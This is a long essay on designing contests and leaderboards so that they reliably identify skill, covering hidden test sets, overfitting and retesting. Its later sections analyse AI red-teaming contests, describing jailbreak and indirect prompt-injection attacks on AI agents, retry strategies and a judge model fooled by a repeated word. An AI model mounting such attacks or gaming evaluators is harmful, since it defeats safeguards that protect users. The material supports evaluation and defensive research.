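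In a later study of TopCoder, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) followed 2,775 contestants through 755 contests. Most people did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. This suggests that extra rivals may also make it easier for the best entrants to win, by widening the gap between them and everyone else. The usual effect of a larger field is the opposite, because more people have a chance to be lucky. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much luck the contest involves.

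### Single contests, knockouts and round robins

The organiser also chooses how entrants compete. In a single contest, everyone performs once and the best performance wins. In a knockout, players meet in pairs and only the winners continue. In a round robin, everyone plays everyone else and the player with the most wins comes first. Ryvkin and Ortmann compared how often the best player wins under each format. They assumed that everyone always tries their hardest, so their results are only about selection. They modelled luck as normally distributed and drawn anew for every match.

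The table shows their results when luck has the same standard deviation as skill. The Pareto distribution has a heavy upper tail, so it has about ten times as many players more than three standard deviations above the average as the normal distribution does. In the uniform distribution, skill is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum.

| Players | Distribution of skill | Single contest | Knockout | Round robin |
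|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Normal | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| 8 | Pareto | 46% | 49% | 56% |
| 8 | Uniform | 42% | 45% | 49% |
| 128 | Normal | 22% | 30% | 68% |
| 128 | Pareto | 69% | 73% | 85% |
| 128 | Uniform | 6% | 8% | 19% |

With four players, the format hardly matters. If skill is normally distributed, the best player wins 58% of the time in a single contest and 60% in the other formats. With 128 players, the round robin is far better, but it needs 8,128 matches, whereas a knockout needs 127. The distribution of skill matters as much as the format. In a single contest among 128 players, the best player wins more than two-thirds of the time if skill has a heavy tail, but almost never if skill is uniformly distributed, because many players are nearly as good as the best.

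The format also matters little when there is very little luck or a great deal of it. The best player nearly always wins in the first case, and every format is close to a lottery in the second. For round robins with 256 players and normally distributed skill, Ryvkin and Ortmann found a range in which more luck helps the best player. The other strong players lose more matches to one another, which lowers their scores more than upsets lower the best player's.

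Much of the round robin's advantage comes from measuring people more often. In a field of 128, each player performs 127 times instead of once, and every additional player gives everyone else another match. The best player's chance of winning can therefore rise as the field grows, from 55% with 16 players to 68% with 128 in the normal case. If the organiser could score each performance and average all 127 scores, that chance would be roughly 85%, higher than with counting wins, which ignores how large each win was. In most AI safety contests entrants don't play each other, so the organiser can get this benefit by giving everyone more items.

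The knockout is more useful as a model when items are expensive. It makes no more comparisons than a single contest, but in a field of 128 the players who keep winning perform up to seven times, with independent luck each time, so the extra measurement goes to those who might be the best. An organiser can do something similar by retesting the leading entrants on fresh items. Unlike a strict knockout, this doesn't require eliminating a strong entrant after one unlucky result.

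### Steep prizes and who enters

Laboratory experiments give some support to splitting the prize money. Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, had people solve mazes under different prize schemes. People solved the fewest mazes when pay didn't depend on performance, more when there was one large prize, and the most when there were several prizes of different sizes. The difference was greatest when they had already seen how many mazes they and the others had solved in a practice round. This fits the idea that people who know they are unlikely to come first will still work for a smaller prize. The result concerns total output, so it doesn't show which scheme best identified the most skilled solver.

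A steep prize could still help selection if it attracted better people. *Selection in Tournaments* models chess players who know their usual strength and current form when deciding whether to enter a tournament. Stronger players are more likely to enter, and a larger total prize increases participation. But under some conditions, the weaker players who enter are mostly those in unusually good form, so they should play better than their ratings suggest. That good form counts as luck and makes weak entrants harder to distinguish from strong ones.

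Steep prizes may also favor people with other income, regardless of ability. Lazear and Rosen compared hypothetical workers with the same ability and attitude to risk but different amounts of other income. Each worker's output averaged about 1. Workers with 100 units of other income preferred the contest to payment by output until the variance of luck reached about 3, while those with 25 units preferred it only when the variance was below 0.2. By the same reasoning, a month-long contest with one large prize may lose able people who can't afford to work for nothing, while those with savings or an employer's support still enter.

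Reducing the cash prize doesn't necessarily make the incentives less steep. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests offered money, and its executives saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes. Extra rivals also lowered average scores by about as much in contests without cash prizes as in those with them. Companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating, and coming first brought much more prestige than any other place. An AI safety contest that shares its money widely but offers job interviews only to the leaders could therefore still have steep incentives.

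None of these studies measures how often steep prizes lead people to gamble. People solving mazes have little opportunity to gamble, and a TopCoder entrant with 75 minutes has far fewer long shots to choose from than a red-teamer with a month. The maze experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard people will work for several prizes than of whether those prizes would discourage long shots or exaggerated forecasts.

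## Studies of hidden test sets and second rounds

Kaggle has run machine-learning competitions since 2010, and its records are some of the best evidence on how well contest scores hold up on fresh items. Entrants usually submit predictions for a whole test set many times. Kaggle secretly divides the set in two. During the competition, a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on one part. At the end, Kaggle ranks entrants by their scores on the other, private part, which serves as a held-out round.

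A public leaderboard score can overstate an entrant's skill for two reasons. The entrant may have used the leaderboard's feedback to tune their entry to its particular test items, which is known as overfitting. Or there may be so few items that someone gets a high score by luck, without any tuning. Hiding the final items fixes the first problem but not the second, because luck still affects scores a lot when the hidden set is small.

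### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

An entrant who knows nothing about the task can reach a surprisingly high leaderboard score using only the leaderboard's feedback. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) imagine a test set of 12,000 yes-or-no items, 4,000 of which count towards the public leaderboard. The entrant submits many sets of random answers and keeps those that score better than 50%. The entrant then submits the most common answer to each item among the sets they kept.

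A random set of answers gets 50% of the public items right, give or take about 0.8 points. The sets that the entrant keeps average about 50.6%, and the majority vote combines their slight advantages. After 400 random submissions, the combined entry should get about 57% of the public items right, whereas the luckiest single submission would get only about 52%. On the other 8,000 items, the combined entry is still right half the time, because the leaderboard scores contain no information about them.

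The false gain grows like √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of public items. On a leaderboard with only 100 items, about ten random submissions would therefore produce the same seven-point false gain.

Many entrants try a change and keep it if the public score improves, which is milder than submitting random answers. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), one entrant's record of doing this, compares the effects of 65 changes on the public and private scores. The two effects had the same sign in 45 cases, so the leaderboard was a useful guide but not a reliable one. One set of corrections, the best of about 20 that the entrant tried, improved the public score by 0.009 but made the private score very slightly worse.

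### What the Ladder reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, limits what entrants learn from the leaderboard. It compares each new submission's score with the team's previous best. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the old score stays. With a margin of one percentage point, a team whose best score is 70% would still see 70% after submitting an entry that scored 70.6%, but would see 72% after one that scored 72.3%.

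This defeats the random-guessing trick, because the team no longer learns which of its failed submissions did slightly better than chance. More generally, a score that can only rise in steps of size *η* can rise at most about 1/*η* times, and every other reply repeats a number the team already has. Even over thousands of submissions, a team could therefore receive relatively few different sequences of replies, which could lead it to submit relatively few different entries. Blum and Hardt bound the chance that luck inflates the score of any of these possible entries.

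The guarantee is that, with high probability, the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best entry the team has submitted so far. With a suitable margin, the error is at most a constant times

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3),

however cleverly the team uses the feedback. Under the ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, while here it grows more slowly than the logarithm. The Ladder makes no promise about the scores of submissions that fail to improve on the best. That is how it gets around earlier results that no efficient method can accurately score an unlimited series of submissions, each chosen in the light of earlier replies.

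This worst-case guarantee is weak at the size of most contests. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the proof allows an error of more than 20 percentage points. Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version that automatically sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. In their experiment with 4,000 public items, this version kept the random guesser's score close to that of the luckiest single guess.

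They then replayed a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. The only change in the private top ten was a swap between sixth and eighth place. The Ladder therefore did no harm there, but the contest had shown little overfitting for it to prevent.

Hardt (2017) later reduced the error to the order of 1/*n*^0.4 by adding randomness, in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when an entrant has several accounts, the number of test items needed to keep the error low grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that when a benchmark has many rankings, many more submissions can be the best at something. A contest that publishes a separate leaderboard for every target model reveals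 more about its hidden test set than one that publishes a single total.

### How much overfitting Kaggle entrants did

Overfitting was rarer in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. If entrants had been overfitting, later submissions would have kept improving on the public items but not on the private ones.

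The study found almost no overfitting to the public test sets. In the competition with the most submissions, more than 35,000, public and private scores agreed closely. In most of the 34 competitions, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points, and it was about as often negative as positive. The top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, showed somewhat larger gaps. In one large contest, their public scores were about one point too high. A statistical test also found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, but with test sets of this size it could detect differences too small to matter.

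Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not divided its items at random. Another had about 4,000 items, but they all came from brain recordings of seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 items, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers and suggested at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. AI safety contests with 50 or 100 items look much more like the outliers than the rest, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

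Blum and Hardt had already suggested why ordinary entrants overfit so little. Someone who uses the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry is well above their previous best is, in effect, running the Ladder on themselves. An AI agent that searches automatically through many versions may not limit itself in this way. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses agents that enter old Kaggle competitions and use the same validation data both to guide their search and to pick a final submission. In earlier experiments that it cites, the share of competitions in which agents won medals rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the final submission was picked by test score instead. Part of that gain is also luck, because picking by test score partly favors whichever submission the test items happened to suit.

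Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, worry more about leakage, where entrants get information about the answers that they shouldn't have. They wrote as Kaggle staff, so they aren't neutral about the claim in the title, but they have seen many contests go wrong. In one, the organisers added artificial alien signals to real radio telescope data. The program that made the signals used less precise numbers than the real data, which left a tiny trace that was enough to tell them apart. A private test set doesn't prevent this, because its items contain the same trace. An interpretability contest with planted flaws could easily have this problem.

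A hidden test set also becomes less reliable as the organiser reports more scores on it, because each score reveals a little about the tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, even though nobody outside their team had seen the tasks.

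### Why ranks change when scores hardly do

Roelofs and colleagues chose to study scores rather than ranks. When many entrants have nearly the same score, small differences between the public and private items can reorder them completely, even if nobody has overfitted. Their result therefore does little to reassure an organiser who pays only first place. In Blum and Hardt's photo contest, the entry with the best public score differed significantly from only two of the next nine entries on the private items.

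Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reviewed 150 medical imaging challenges held up to the end of 2016. The median task had 20 test cases. For the 56 tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline structures in images, they recalculated the rankings using new sets of test cases drawn at random from the original ones. The winner reliably stayed first in only 21% of the tasks under the most common measure of accuracy, and in 11% and 9% under two others.

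The preprint of the same study, *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), reports that removing a single test case sometimes changed the winner. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could have come first if the right case had been removed. Changing the measure also affected the rankings. One program came last of ten under a standard measure of distance but first under a variant that ignores the most extreme 5% of errors. Rankings were more stable when the organisers averaged each program's scores and then ranked the programs than when they ranked the programs on each case and then averaged the ranks.

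These contests are old, but small test sets are still common in the field. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. They estimated that in 86% of the papers on classifying images and 53% of those on outlining structures, there was more than a 5% chance that the top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up. A typical improvement was one percentage point, and a typical classification test set had 500 images. Establishing such a small improvement would take at least eight times as many images. The papers rarely reported how similar the methods' errors were, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate this, but their conclusion held across a range of estimates.

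*SOTA or Luck?* isolates the effect of having too few tasks. It ranks language models on a random half of a benchmark's tasks and rescores them on the other half. Tuning a model to the benchmark would raise its scores on both halves equally, so any average drop in the leader's score comes from selecting a lucky leader. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the selection half was off by about 2.4 percentage points on average, and the error was generally larger on smaller benchmarks. On the full task sets, the estimated inflation was 3.9 points for a benchmark with 50 tasks and 0.1 points for one with 988. Keeping the tasks private does not change this inflation.

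A held-out round can make the final ranking less reliable if the organiser sets aside too few items. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search-engine leaderboard, rescored entries on 45 private queries instead of the 5,793 public ones. The public leader came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. Its rank also varied much more when the researchers resampled the queries, because there were only 45. So few queries can't show whether the public leader had overfitted or been unlucky.

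### Picking the best of many private attempts

An entrant can also exploit luck without learning anything about the items, by entering several times and reporting only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accuses large AI companies of doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

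To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. If a company tested 27 identical copies with errors of that size, the best copy would on average score about 22 points too high.

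LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and says any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also objects to a simulation in the paper, for which Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena is right that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which enters models on it.

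The more useful part of LMArena's reply is the distinction between better models and lucky votes in its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*. Variants can differ in quality, and a company that tests many and releases the best has found a better model, which is what a benchmark is for. Only the part of the gain that comes from lucky votes is a problem, and new votes reduce it. LMArena therefore promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release.

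Those fresh votes work best if the old ones no longer count. Suppose the chosen variant has 3,000 votes that overstate its score by 11 points, and then gets 2,000 fresh ones. Pooling all 5,000 would still overstate the score by about 7 points. The fresh votes alone would have no bias from the earlier selection, though they would be noisier because there are fewer of them.

Fresh votes won't remove every advantage. Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. As its share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. But if a model has learned what a particular crowd likes, it will do just as well on new questions from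 the same crowd. Under the definitions used here, that is skill at items of that kind. An organiser who wants to test broader skill has to draw the hidden items from a different source.

### Retesting the leaders on fresh items

A second round can concentrate the marking on the leaders. In the earlier contest, one entrant succeeds on 60% of items and each of 299 rivals on 55%, and a single round of 100 items gave the better entrant a 4% chance of winning. In a two-round version, the top 15 go on to a final with 400 new items, and the final score alone decides the winner.

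The organiser marks 300 × 100 results in the opening round and 15 × 400 in the final, for a total of 36,000. The same effort would pay for 120 items each in a single round. These are the better entrant's chances under both plans and a third that also costs 36,000, using normal approximations:

| Items for everyone | Finalists | Fresh items in the final | Chance of reaching the final | Chance of winning |
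|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | – | – | – | 5% |
| 100 | 15 | 400 | 26% | 16% |
| 60 | 30 | 600 | 31% | 20% |

The final more than triples the better entrant's chance of winning. A single round would need about 330 items per entrant to give the same chance, which is nearly three times as much marking.

Most of the remaining failures happen in the opening round. An entrant needs a score of about 63% to finish in the top 15 and reach the final. The better entrant averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so they reach the final only 26% of the time. Once there, they beat the other 14 about 61% of the time, which makes their overall chance of winning about 16% (0.26 × 0.61). Doubling the final to 800 items would raise that chance to 22%, but even an infinitely long final couldn't raise it above 26%.

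The third plan does better because it lets more people into the final. Its opening round has only 60 items, so it measures everyone less accurately, but the top 30 places are easier to reach and the marking saved allows a longer final. Admitting more people can also hurt the better entrant if it leaves too few items for each finalist. If the organiser keeps 100 items in the opening round and spreads the final's marking over 30 people, with 200 items each, the better entrant's chance drops to about 11%.

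Retesting works well here because there is one standout to find. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in allocating a fixed number of human judgments to detect whether people prefer one model to another. Screening the types of prompt and then concentrating on the promising ones worked better than an even spread when the preference showed up in only a few types, but worse when it was spread thinly across all of them, because the screening wasted judgments. By analogy, a final round is less useful to an organiser who wants to rank the whole field, or to separate many good entrants from many slightly worse ones.

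The finalists' opening scores will be well above their true success rates. Rivals who make the top 15 average about 65% in the opening round, although their true success rate is 55%, so their scores fall by about 10 points in the final. An organiser who didn't expect this drop might suspect them of overfitting or cheating, but they were only lucky in the opening round. The better entrant's opening score is also inflated, to about 66% when they qualify.

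Opening scores therefore help very little in identifying the best finalist. The true difference in success rates is 5 points, but finalists' opening scores differ by only about 1 point on average, because everyone needed a high score to get in. Adding opening scores to the final scores would improve the better entrant's chance of winning in this example by no more than a percentage point or two. If entrants could tune their work to the opening items, adding those scores could easily reduce that chance.

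The winner's score in the final is inflated too, because it is the highest of 15 scores. When one of the 55% rivals wins, their score averages about 59%.

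## Records of red-teaming challenges and jailbreak bounties

Red-teaming challenges rarely have a held-out round. Entrants know what they have to make each model do, and they can usually try as often as they like. This removes some of the luck that affects scores on small hidden test sets, but it makes a high score depend partly on how much time an entrant has.

The most detailed record comes from the agent challenge that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The organisers released 44 forbidden behaviours in four weekly waves. Each combination of model and behaviour counted once per entrant, so repeating a success earned no further credit.

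Gray Swan split the $171,800 in prizes five ways:

| Prize | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | The leaders in each of the first three weeks, and the top 100 overall |
| Share per break | $45,000 | Entrants in proportion to their breaks, if they earned at least $100 in all |
| First breaks | $25,800 | The first entrant to break all of a week's behaviours on one model, at $300 a time |
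| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 entrants who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new users to score a break |

Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 people, and the top ten received about 31% of the money. The overall prizes for total number of breaks were fairly flat, at $2,000 for first place and $500 each for 6th through 50th. The top ten's published winnings, minus their other prizes, come to roughly a dollar per break for each person. The money was therefore far from winner-take-all, although only ten people got the fast-tracked job interviews.

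### Five winners with the same score

The top five entrants all finished with exactly 924 breaks, which was probably the maximum. Neither the rules nor the results state a maximum, and 22 models with 44 behaviours each would allow 968. But two of the models joined the contest late, and Gray Swan probably left one of them out of the count, since 21 models with 44 behaviours each gives 924.

Five entrants finished tied at 924 on Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which was almost certainly the maximum possible score. There were also ties for first in the weekly scores, with two entrants at 180 in the first week, four at 180 in the second, and five at 220 in the third. Both 180 and 220 are multiples of 20, the number of models available from the start. The live leaderboard kept counting breaks after the contest closed, and some entrants added to their totals, but the same five people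 are still at 924 and nobody is above them.

The break counts therefore can't show which of the five is best, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. One entrant came first in each of the first three weeks on a speed tie-break but finished fourth overall. This entrant seemed to be consistently fast, but the speed ranking also depended on who was free at 1 pm Eastern time on Saturdays, when the new behaviours always appeared.

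The tie-break made little difference to the top five. First place paid $1,000 more than fifth, and all five got the interview. The tie-break didn't decide who got the last interview either, because the tenth-place entrant had 835 breaks and the eleventh had 751.

Speed mattered more through the other prizes. The fourth-placed entrant won $9,262 in total, the most of anyone in the top ten. The fifth-placed entrant had the same number of breaks but won $3,659. Of the $5,603 difference, $2,700 came from first-break bounties and $2,050 from weekly placings.

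### Weekly leaders and the hours they put in

Each week had new behaviours, so the weekly rankings are a rough check on luck. Seven of the first week's top ten were also in the top ten in the second and third weeks. Twenty-six of the first week's top 40 were in the top 40 again in the second.

The leaders' scores hardly fell, either. The first week's top ten averaged 175 breaks that week and 168 the next, while the average entrant made about 8 a week (31 over the whole month). If luck had accounted for half of the variation in weekly scores, the leaders should have dropped about halfway to the average, to around 90. They lost only about 4% of their lead over the average entrant, so luck apparently had little to do with who reached the top. This contest did much better in that respect than the forecasting tournaments discussed earlier, in which the best entrant may never win.

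The contest still measured more than ability. The same models returned every week, so entrants could reuse what they had learned about a model's weaknesses. People with a free month also had an advantage every week. One entrant came 11th in the first week with 168 breaks, then practically stopped and finished 95th overall with 174. Another came 5th in the second week with 178 and finished 76th overall with 266. Both finished behind people who never had nearly as good a week but kept competing for all four.

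Persistence counts as skill in the sense used here because it shows up again on new items, and an employer may well want it. But an employer who picked only from the final top ten would have missed two people who, for at least one week, did about as well as anyone in that group.

### What free retries reward

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

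1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 0.5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 39% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. Someone twice as good, with a 1% chance per attempt, reaches only 63% after 100. When the chance per attempt, *p*, is small, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is close to 1 − *e*^(−*np*), so doubling the number of attempts raises it about as much as doubling one's ability.

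An attack success rate of 0.5% is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that rate for the most robust of 13 models in a later Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The contest ran for three weeks and offered $40,000. Its 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

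The top 50 users made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 79 attempts and 2.5 successes for the other 414 users. Dziemian and colleagues mention "a small number of skilled participants", but if the top 50 had equal shares of attempts and successes, their success rate was about 3%, no better than everyone else's. They had more successes because they made more attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also found that, for every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest.

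The leaders may still have had special ability. The 50 most active users may not be exactly the 50 most successful, and the leaders may have spent more of their time on the hardest targets, which would lower their success rate.

The 2025 agent challenge also suggests that ability mattered. Five entrants reached the maximum of 924 breaks. At the average success rate on each model, that would have taken about 29,500 attempts, or almost 1,000 a day for a month, and the rules banned automation. An entrant can paste the same text into many models quickly, but these five probably did succeed more often than average. Gray Swan could settle this by publishing each entrant's number of attempts alongside their breaks.

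Persistent entrants help a sponsor learn how well a model will withstand attacks, because real attackers can keep trying too. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, recommends such contests for testing models against people who keep adapting their attacks. It doesn't list identifying talented red-teamers as a purpose.

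### LLMail-Inject's scoring

LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest on attacking an AI email assistant, gave much more weight to speed. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the contest aimed to improve defences and make the attacks better known. The main phase ran for eight weeks from December 2024 and had 40 targets, each combining a task, a model and a defence. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 621 people in 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, of which only 3,018 succeeded. The four highest-scoring teams won money.

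A team's score depended on how many targets it beat, with bonus points for beating a target before other teams did and more points for targets that few teams had beaten. Ties went to the team whose first successes came earlier on average. Failed submissions carried no penalty.

The order bonus makes the score on every target depend partly on timing, whereas speed affected Gray Swan's ranking only when entrants were tied. A strong team that heard about the contest in January would have missed the early bonuses and might have lost even if it beat every target.

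The difficulty weights, which give more points for hard targets, make more sense, because targets that every good team beats can't separate the good teams. But the number of teams that beat a target depends on how many tried it, so an easy target that most teams ignored would look hard. In their own analysis, Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid this by dividing the number of teams that beat a target by the number that attempted it. Organisers could use the same ratio for scoring, although a target that only strong teams attempted would then look easier than it is.

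The free retries left a useful record of how much teams differed. This table covers only teams that eventually succeeded, and shows how many submissions they made before their first success against each kind of defence:

| Defence | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A trained classifier | 89 | 426 |
| A monitor of the model's internal activity | 159 | 519 |
| An AI judge | 506 | 948 |

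If every team had the same chance of success on every submission, the number of failures before the first success would follow a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about equal to its average. The actual standard deviations are two to five times the averages, so luck alone can't explain the spread. Part of the spread comes from pooling easier and harder targets, and the rest probably comes from differences between teams, including what they had learned from earlier targets. These figures are some of the better evidence that red-teaming skill varies a lot, but they can't show how much of a winning team's lead comes from skill.

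Retries also favour teams that automate. One of the winning teams used a language model to generate variants of its attack, which the Gray Swan challenge would have prohibited. Allowing this and prohibiting it are both defensible, but the choice affects who wins.

A contest can let people retry freely and still consider how many attempts they needed. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, breaks ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by success rate, then by speed. Putting success rate first rewards entrants who get the same result in fewer attempts, regardless of when they had time to play. It may also discourage people from experimenting, or lead them to practise elsewhere before submitting.

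### Running a winning attack again

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and reran each one on every model, including the one it had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, at least half of the attacks that had broken a model worked on it again. The rate was similar for several weaker models. The researchers warn that judging each attack on a single run "might lead to unreliable results".

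If every attempt on the most robust model had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about one in 200 successful attacks would have worked again when rerun. At least half did, so most attempts must have had almost no chance and a few must have had a good one. An entrant who makes 500 different attempts is therefore mostly searching for an attack that works. Finding one takes some skill, and how quickly they find it depends partly on luck.

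An organiser can filter out flukes by running each claimed break ten times and accepting it only if at least five runs succeed:

| True success rate of the attack | Passes a single run | Passes at least 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% |

The difference is even greater when entrants can resubmit. Someone who submits an attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting it accepted within ten submissions if each is judged on a single run. Under the stricter rule, the chance is only 1.6%, so entrants would have to improve a weak attack instead of repeating it.

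An organiser needs to rerun only the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues considered it impractical to evaluate every attack more than once because there were so many, but rerunning each success in their contest ten times would have taken about 86,000 runs, roughly a third as many as the entrants had already made.

Reruns could also separate entrants who tie at the maximum score. Gray Swan could have run each of the top five entrants' 924 breaks ten times and ranked the entrants by average success rate. This would have taken 46,200 runs, less than 3% of the number of attempts in the contest. Chance in the reruns would have changed the gap between two entrants' averages by less than one percentage point on average, so a gap of two points would probably have been real. Gray Swan would have needed to announce the rule in advance, because otherwise entrants would have had a reason to stop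 at the first success, however unreliable the attack.

A buyer of findings may not want the five-in-ten rule, because an attack that works one time in ten reveals a serious flaw if an attacker can try it a hundred times. The organiser can pay for any confirmed flaw and use the reruns only for the ranking.

### Many breaks from one discovery

Nine hundred breaks provide fewer than 900 independent pieces of evidence, because similar attacks can work on many targets. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one person that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In LLMail-Inject, teams noticed that attacks that worked against the strongest defence tended to work on other targets too.

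The reliability formula given earlier assumes independent luck. If instead the luck on any two of *k* items has a correlation of *ρ*, the items are worth only

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *k* at 924 and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation in a red-teaming contest, so 0.05 is only an illustration. But somebody who happened to try one good idea early could get hundreds of breaks from it, and the weekly rankings wouldn't reveal this as luck while the idea kept working on the same models. A new set of models would be a better test.

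A judge can make the same mistake repeatedly. In the 2025 challenge, a program or a panel of three AI models decided whether most attempts counted. Zou and colleagues read a sample of the accepted breaks and found some that didn't meet the actual criteria, though they don't report how common these were. For example, one entrant passed a test for writing in French with a single French word repeated many times.

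Entrants could appeal, first to a stronger AI model and then to a human at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because nobody has a reason to appeal against an undeserved success. Rerunning the attack wouldn't catch one either if the same judge scored the new run. When Zou and colleagues turned the results into a benchmark, they first filtered the breaks with a stricter judge. An organiser could filter the leaders' breaks the same way before awarding prizes.

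### First-to-find bounties

OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 pays only the first person to find a qualifying universal jailbreak. This is reasonable, because a second jailbreak is worth less to OpenAI once it has one to study, and the rule encourages people to report quickly. But the payment is evidence only that one person found a qualifying jailbreak before anyone else reported one.

A simple model of a race shows that finishing first is weak evidence of skill. Suppose each tester's chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, and tester *i* succeeds at an average rate of *λᵢ* per hour. The chance that tester *i* finishes first is then *λᵢ* divided by the sum of all testers' rates. If one tester is twice as fast as each of 49 equally fast rivals, that tester's chance of winning is 2/(2 + 49), or about 4%. Averaged over many such races, the winner is only about 4% faster than an ordinary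 rival.

If a jailbreak takes five steps instead of one, each with the same kind of random waiting time, the fast tester's chance of finishing first rises from 4% to about 17%, because good and bad luck on separate steps partly cancel. Winning a bounty that takes weeks of cumulative work is therefore better evidence of skill than winning one that can be solved with a single inspired guess. The fast tester still loses about five times out of six, and these figures assume that everyone starts at the same time.

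Gray Swan's first-break bounties are an unusually large set of races to be first. The company paid 86 bounties of $300 each to 20 people. If 100 equally fast entrants had competed independently, about 58 of them would have won at least one. The winners as a group were therefore faster than the other entrants, although races within a week were not independent, because one good attack could win several.

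But the results don't match the overall ranking very well:

| Final rank | Total breaks | First-break bounties |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 924 | 11 |
| 5th | 924 | 2 |
| 6th | 910 | 12 |
| 7th | 899 | 0 |
| 9th | 843 | 0 |
| 60th | 401 | 7 |
| 73rd | 285 | 5 |
| 90th | 190 | 6 |

The entrants in 60th, 73rd and 90th place won 18 bounties between them, while those in 7th and 9th won none. The three lower-ranked entrants seem to have been good at breaking certain models very quickly, and didn't try to break everything. In the second week, entrants claimed seven of the 21 bounties within about two hours of the release and all but one within 24 hours. The remaining bounty was for a model added to the contest later. Anyone who was busy that weekend had little chance of winning a bounty from that release.

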